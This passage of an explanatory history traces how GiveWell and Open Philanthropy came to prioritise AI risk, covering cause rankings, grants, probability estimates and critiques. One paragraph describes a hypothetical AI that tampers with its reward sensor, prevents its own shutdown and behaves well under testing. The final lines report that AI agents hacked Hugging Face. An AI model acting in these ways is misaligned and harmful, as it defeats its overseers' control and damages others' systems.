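AI did not fully fit the description of its level either. In the companion post, GiveWell described second-level causes as ones with a strong possibility of useful, unfunded work in the near future, but it had called the opportunities in AI highly uncertain. It seems to have given AI the benefit of the doubt, which is reasonable for a cause with the top risk rating.

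### Why biosecurity came first

GiveWell considered biosecurity the most threatening risk on the list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", judging by the probability of a massive global disruption. The opportunities for a funder distinguished the two risks more clearly than the level of danger did. GiveWell was fairly convinced that a funder could improve preparedness, for example through disease surveillance, stockpiles of medical countermeasures and controls on risky research. The Ebola outbreak in West Africa had drawn new attention to biosecurity, but GiveWell would have been surprised if other funders soon took up most of the promising work.

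Biosecurity was also the best fit for a full-time hire, for several reasons:

- **Public money.** Because governments spent far more on biosecurity than philanthropists did, a donor might do most good by influencing how they used their budgets, but would need to understand a complicated field to do it.
- **Two time horizons.** Some measures help against natural pandemics now and against engineered ones later. Visible early benefits can make a programme easier to sustain, but they can also draw it away from the long-term threat. GiveWell thought a specialist would be especially useful for comparing projects with such different horizons.
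- **Many places to work.** Preparations range from local to global, and a funder could support governments, international bodies, nonprofits or companies.

A cause's readiness for a hire counted heavily in the ranking. In the sister post, GiveWell put the policy causes in which it wanted to hire at the top of its list, above causes that it found very promising in concept but in which it knew of few possible grants. Karnofsky wrote in the review that similar reasoning applied to catastrophic risks, and the gap between biosecurity and AI fits this reasoning well. But a high need for a specialist was not enough by itself, since nuclear weapons and climate change both had that need and ranked lower than AI.

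### Why GiveWell waited on AI

In the companion post, GiveWell called AI "highly important and worthy of investment" and gave two reasons for holding back.

One reason for AI's ranking was that the field had few researchers or organisations to support. GiveWell explained this difficulty most fully in its discussion of geoengineering, which had the same problem. It said that a specialist in such a field might have to interest people in grants they were not looking for, and it was unsure whether this would be wise or efficient.

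This reasoning is in tension with the project's own tests, which favour less crowded causes. Both can be right, because an extra grant may do more good in a neglected field even if a full-time employee may have trouble finding enough grants to make there. The weakness of waiting is that someone has to build the field, and a funder with a lot of money and few constraints may be well placed to do it, but GiveWell left the question open.

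The other reason was Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. GiveWell did not know which opportunities would remain after the Institute had distributed the money, and it planned to stay in close contact with the Institute to see what gaps were left. The small number of researchers in the field made this doubt more serious, because a gift of that size might cover much of the worthwhile work they could do.

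### What the verbal ratings can support

GiveWell gave numbers for few of its likelihood ratings. "Very likely" meant more than 50% and "relatively likely" meant more than 20%, but GiveWell applied neither phrase to AI and gave no number for "plausible".

Among the highest-damage scenarios, GiveWell called an engineered pandemic "quite plausible", a misaligned AI agent "plausible" and a nuclear winter "somewhat plausible". Readers can infer that it thought the pandemic was the most likely of the three and the nuclear winter the least, but not whether it thought the pandemic was twice or fifty times as likely as the AI scenario.

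GiveWell described the worst outcomes of geoengineering, climate change and geomagnetic storms as "somewhat conjunctive, but plausible". A reader, Martin Randall, asked in the comments on the companion post what the phrase meant. Karnofsky replied on 12 March that such a scenario needs more than one fairly specific event to happen together, which makes it less likely, other things being equal. He added that for the most uncertain risks, this was "most of what we have to go on" in judging which was more likely.

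The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. If a continental blackout had a 10% chance of happening and then a 20% chance of leading to war, the chance of both would be 2%. Karnofsky's explanation therefore implies that GiveWell thought the worst climate scenario was less likely than a misaligned AI agent, although it called both "plausible".

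The principle is weaker for comparing unrelated risks. Two independent events that each have an 80% chance will both happen 64% of the time, far more often than a single event with a 10% chance. Whether a scenario counts as conjunctive also depends on how someone describes it. GiveWell's geomagnetic storm scenario included the blackout and the political instability after it, so it had at least two steps. The AI scenario stops at the existence of a powerful agent with the wrong values. In a fuller description, someone builds such a system within the century, its values are misaligned, and people fail to stop it. That description is conjunctive too, but GiveWell did not label the AI scenario that way.

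The severity ratings also seem to measure the wrong thing. One column was supposed to show how likely each scenario was to cause a global catastrophe if it happened, and how large the catastrophe would be, but its entries look like second estimates of the chance of the scenario itself. For an asteroid more than 10 km across, the entry is "Extremely unlikely, with relatively high certainty". That makes sense as the chance of an impact, but not as the chance of a catastrophe once the asteroid has hit.

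Likelihood alone cannot explain AI's "High" rating. GiveWell gave a misaligned agent and a complete failure of antibiotics the same likelihood rating, yet it rated the overall risk from antibiotic resistance "Low". The difference presumably came from how much damage the staff expected, but the sheet has no usable rating of expected damage.

Five months later, Nick Beckstead cited the sheet in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He argued that for almost every risk, a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people is much more likely than one that kills everyone. He considered AI the most debatable case, but thought deliberate misuse was "arguably more likely" than extinction caused by a misaligned agent, an order that the March ratings support.

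Beckstead next argued that lesser catastrophes threaten humanity's long-term future about as much as extinction events do, because civilisation might never fully recover from them. He based this on his own guesses and made a possible exception for AI. The labels "plausible" and "quite plausible" are too vague to support this claim. If a lesser catastrophe is 20 times as likely as extinction, the two threats are equal when civilisation fails to recover in 5% of cases. If it is only twice as likely, the failure rate has to be 50%. The difference between the labels could mean either ratio.

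The vagueness did little harm to the decision GiveWell faced in March. GiveWell was choosing what a small staff should do next, and a more exact probability would not have helped it predict what Musk's money would leave unfunded. Numbers would have been more useful for deciding how much to spend on AI compared with other risks, but GiveWell was not yet making that decision.

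## How did AI become a major priority by 2016?

In March 2015, GiveWell planned only to monitor AI, partly because it did not know what Musk's $10 million would leave for other donors to fund. The Future of Life Institute had already invited researchers to apply for the first part of the money, and GiveWell learned more by reviewing the applications. The Open Philanthropy Project added money to that round of grants, then hired someone who had helped run it. In spring 2016, the project made AI a major priority and devoted more senior staff time to it than to any other cause.

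### The Future of Life Institute grant

The Institute planned to give out about $6 million. Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of nearly $100 million, according to Open Philanthropy. Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with Amodei's help and found that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the Institute to expect at least $1 million more. Open Philanthropy staff attended the review panel's meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal that the panel considered among the strongest.

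GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes 37 winning projects, on subjects from the economic effects of AI to human control of weapons. Two of the three professors whom Berger had interviewed in 2014 won grants for AI safety research. Russell's was to study how machines could learn human values, and Dietterich's was for work on systems that can detect unfamiliar situations.

GiveWell thought the extra projects were very unlikely to get money from this round without its help. Musk had capped his contribution from the start and required the Institute to spend $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted the same amount each year, so every one-year or two-year project that won would leave some of the later money unspent. The Open Philanthropy Project's grant avoided this problem, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer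 period. GiveWell was also concerned about the field as a whole, because this was the first formal competition for AI safety research and good academics might lose interest in the subject if the panel turned them down.

GiveWell disclosed many personal ties to the people involved. Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Beckstead, who took part in the decision to make the grant. One applicant was a paid adviser to the project. MIRI submitted two proposals. Its former director worked for GiveWell, and its current director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. These ties show how small the field was and how hard it was for the staff to get an outsider's view of it. They do not show that the money went to the wrong people, since a panel of experts chose the winners, although Amodei sat on that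 panel.

Open Philanthropy reviewed the results a year and a half into the projects. By the Institute's count, grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy could take little of the credit for these totals, because the competition would have gone ahead without its contribution. Its effect is better judged by the roughly eight of the 37 projects that were below the cut-off when staff decided to contribute. Six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Even this measure is rough, because the Institute might have funded some of the eight anyway by trimming other grants.

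The review was also not independent because it relied on the judgments of Dewey, who had since joined the project, and Lempel, who had handled the grant. Lempel thought the project's involvement had been worth the money but was less confident that it had been worth his time. The staff had become more worried about researchers presenting work as safety research when they would have done it anyway.

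### The case for preparing under uncertainty

The project published its report on AI in August 2015, the same month as the write-up of the grant. It still classed the report as a shallow investigation. The staff did not know when AI would match human abilities, whether it would act as an agent, or how quickly it would overtake people. (Chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.) They argued that this uncertainty was a reason to prepare, because the danger was plausible and the stakes were extremely large.

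Their case for plausibility started with humans' power over other species, which probably comes from greater intelligence. Humans evolved from hominid ancestors in a fairly short time, so the gain in intelligence may have been small in absolute terms, but its effects were enormous. Machines somewhat more intelligent than people might gain similar power over them. The staff also had the impression that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring suitable goals.

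High stakes do not justify spending money unless the money can help, and the staff were unsure that it could. They thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. By then, other people might understand the danger better and do the most important work themselves, which would make early efforts redundant. Open Philanthropy had several replies:

- Powerful AI might come sooner. In one survey, many researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years.
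- A mature research field might take many years to build, so someone would need to start well before the danger was close.
- Some of the research might help with nearer problems, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

These replies show that waiting could be harmful, but they don't show that research done in 2015 would reduce the risk. The staff accepted that it was hard to know in advance whether it would.

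### The September 2015 check-in

By September, GiveWell had raised the priority of AI, but its progress on catastrophic risks was mixed. Its goal in March had been to be in the late stages of a big bet. The AI grant was less than a quarter of the $5 million minimum, and the search for a biosecurity specialist was unfinished. GiveWell suggested that the grant was a big bet "in some sense", because the staff had seen it as a major opportunity and had spent a lot of time on it. This is generous, since GiveWell itself thought that the staff could have made the same grant with less work and used the time saved to look for the biosecurity hire. The U.S. policy team had the same goal and had exceeded it, with one new employee at work and another who had accepted an offer.

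GiveWell had also changed its mind about staffing. In March, it had thought the AI field had too little activity to justify a full-time specialist. It now saw interest and the number of projects growing quickly, and thought the cause might need one. It had begun working with a contractor, Dewey, who surveyed the field and was effectively on trial for a permanent job.

In March, GiveWell said it would narrow its list of causes if it missed its goal. By September, its only top priorities among the catastrophic risks were AI and biosecurity. Geoengineering, which had ranked alongside AI in March, was no longer one of them.

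### What changed between March 2015 and May 2016

Karnofsky announced in April 2016 that AI would be a major priority for the year. Dewey, by then the program officer responsible for the project's AI grants, would work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead would also spend significant time on it. Karnofsky expected this to significantly set back other work, because he and Beckstead would have less time for choosing causes and improving how the project compared grants. The project had also filled the biosecurity job by then. Karnofsky hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but he set no target for AI.

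In May he made the full case on the Open Philanthropy blog, using the project's usual three tests. The table compares his judgments with those from March 2015.

| | March 2015 | May 2016 | Main reasons for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance | High relative risk, with no estimate of when powerful AI might arrive | Extremely high, with at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Long discussions with technical advisers |
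| Crowdedness | Unclear after Musk's gift | Highly neglected, particularly by philanthropists | Good proposals that Musk's money could not cover; Dewey's survey; Musk's move to OpenAI |
| Tractability | Highly uncertain | Reasonable | Conversations about specific technical problems; the 20-year estimate |
| Staffing | Low need for a specialist | One full-time specialist and much of two senior generalists' time | A growing field, and a decision to develop opportunities that were not ready to fund |

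The main doubt in March 2015 had been whether the field was already too crowded, and the grant competition did much to settle it. Musk then turned to OpenAI, a new AI research company, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. He also saw a gap in expertise. Most organisations working on AI risk had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research. But he acknowledged that several well-funded AI laboratories had shown an interest in reducing the risks and might end up doing all the useful work themselves.

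Tractability had been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He used to think that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would probably be irrelevant. This argument was weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. He had also heard about more problems that researchers could start on immediately. One concerned the rewards used in reinforcement learning. A program that plays a video game can raise its reward only by getting a better score. A much more capable system, acting in the world, might find that it could set the sensor that reports its reward permanently to the maximum and prevent anyone from switching it off. It might also behave well in every test, because it would not discover this strategy until it had enough ability and data. The research problem is to design a system that pursues the intended goal instead of the reward.

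In March 2015, GiveWell saw the lack of researchers and organisations to fund as a reason not to hire a specialist. In May 2016, Karnofsky still saw few grants that the project could make quickly, and he normally preferred causes with many such grants because staff time was scarcer than money. He nevertheless concluded that senior staff should spend more time on this cause so that better opportunities would exist later. The field had grown, but the main difference was that he now thought AI important enough to justify building up the field. He planned to review the decision after about a year.

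### The 20-year estimate

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave three more specific ways to qualify:

- AI could do everything that human scientists do to develop a technology that causes such a change.
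- AI could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers.
- A technology based on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could be the main cause of such a change.

A machine could meet this definition without matching people at everything, so transformative AI could arrive before AI with the full range of human abilities.

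Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. In the survey he found most useful, researchers estimated when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. Their median answer was 2024, and the mean was 2034. He gave these answers little weight because he suspected that the researchers had responded without much thought and that people who engage with such questions are unusually enthusiastic about AI.

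He relied more on discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, another young AI researcher. With three other researchers, they were listing the "core open problems" in AI, meaning important kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. If every human skill needs its own algorithm, progress will require a very large number of separate discoveries, but it could be much faster if a few general methods are enough. Deep learning was some evidence that general methods could be enough. In a leading image-recognition contest, the best error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, lower than a trained human's 5.1%, and similar methods had improved speech recognition and computer Go. The group's list was not clearly long, and none of the problems on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the researchers' views implied a chance of 10% or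 more.

Outsiders could not check this, because the list was unpublished. Karnofsky acknowledged that his three main advisers were close friends and not a representative sample, and that the group might have overlooked many problems. He did not expect his post to persuade sceptics, but he said what would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems, or later dates in the surveys. He rejected any comparison with "Pascal's mugging", in which someone uses a vast possible payoff to justify acting on a tiny, arbitrary probability. His reasons were that a 10% chance is not tiny and that the investigation could have produced a lower figure.

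The estimate mattered because a 10% chance reduces the expected value of a benefit to a tenth. Other things being equal, the stakes in AI would have to be more than ten times those of a guaranteed benefit elsewhere. Karnofsky thought they were more than ten times those of any U.S. policy issue the project had studied. Without the estimate, he would probably still have chosen AI as a focus area, but given it a lower priority.

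### Objections and replies

Karnofsky worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community were reinforcing his views. To test those views, the staff asked to talk to 35 AI researchers they did not know well, and tried especially hard to find sceptics. By the May post on the Open Philanthropy blog, they had spoken to 25, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed generally supportive.

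This is modest evidence, because most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, and a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky became only slightly more positive about the cause as a result, which seems about right.

The best-known outside sceptic Karnofsky discussed was Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who compared fearing evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right that some kinds of AI were centuries away. But he had found no systematic argument for that view, and many other researchers disagreed with it.

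Publicity about AI risk could lead governments to regulate too early, which might slow useful research or drive it abroad. It could also make AI researchers hostile to the subject. In 2015 Open Philanthropy guessed that its work would make bad regulation less likely, because governments might regulate AI anyway and would do it better if people had studied the options. By 2016 Karnofsky thought that exaggerated media coverage had already made premature regulation a real possibility. He was willing to fund independent analysts even if they only argued against regulating AI for the foreseeable future.

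Karnofsky accepted that early work might be futile, because transformative AI might be more than 100 years away or preventing catastrophic accidents might turn out to be fairly easy. His main reply was that grants could increase the number of capable people who thought about the risks, which would be useful even if their first projects failed. This reply is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to detect. If researchers relabel their existing work to win grants, as the staff later feared, the field can appear to grow without more people working on the problem.

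Karnofsky came to think he should have recognized earlier that AI risk was a promising cause. In his 2016 document for Open Philanthropy about changing his mind, he wrote that he hoped to "recognize it faster" next time. He planned to be slower to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against an idea, and to give more weight to arguments that were getting attention from the relevant people in effective altruism. The second change could make the echo chamber worse, since it gives more influence to the community he already worried about relying on.

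Later critics have worried more about the funder's power. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, acknowledged that some people thought the funder had undue influence on the AI policy debate. He replied that its grantees disagreed profoundly with one another and that he wanted more funders to enter the field. One commenter on that post argued that a single dominant donor was unhealthy for AI safety. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the funder has also become a target for people in the AI industry who think safety fears are overstated.

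### Halfway to 2036

Karnofsky stepped down as chief executive in 2023 to work on AI safety full-time, and Berger now runs the organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists more than 480 grants. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an outside estimate of about $336 million in AI safety funding from 2017 to 2024. Berger wrote in 2024 that the funder had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called Karnofsky's 2016 view of AI "very prescient", but thought the funder had since expanded its spending on technical safety research too slowly. That spending rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

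In the same letter, Berger wrote that AI systems were starting to do significant amounts of engineering work themselves, and that people who expected human-level AI soon had made better predictions than he had. He still described transformative AI as something to prepare for. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the attack, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start.
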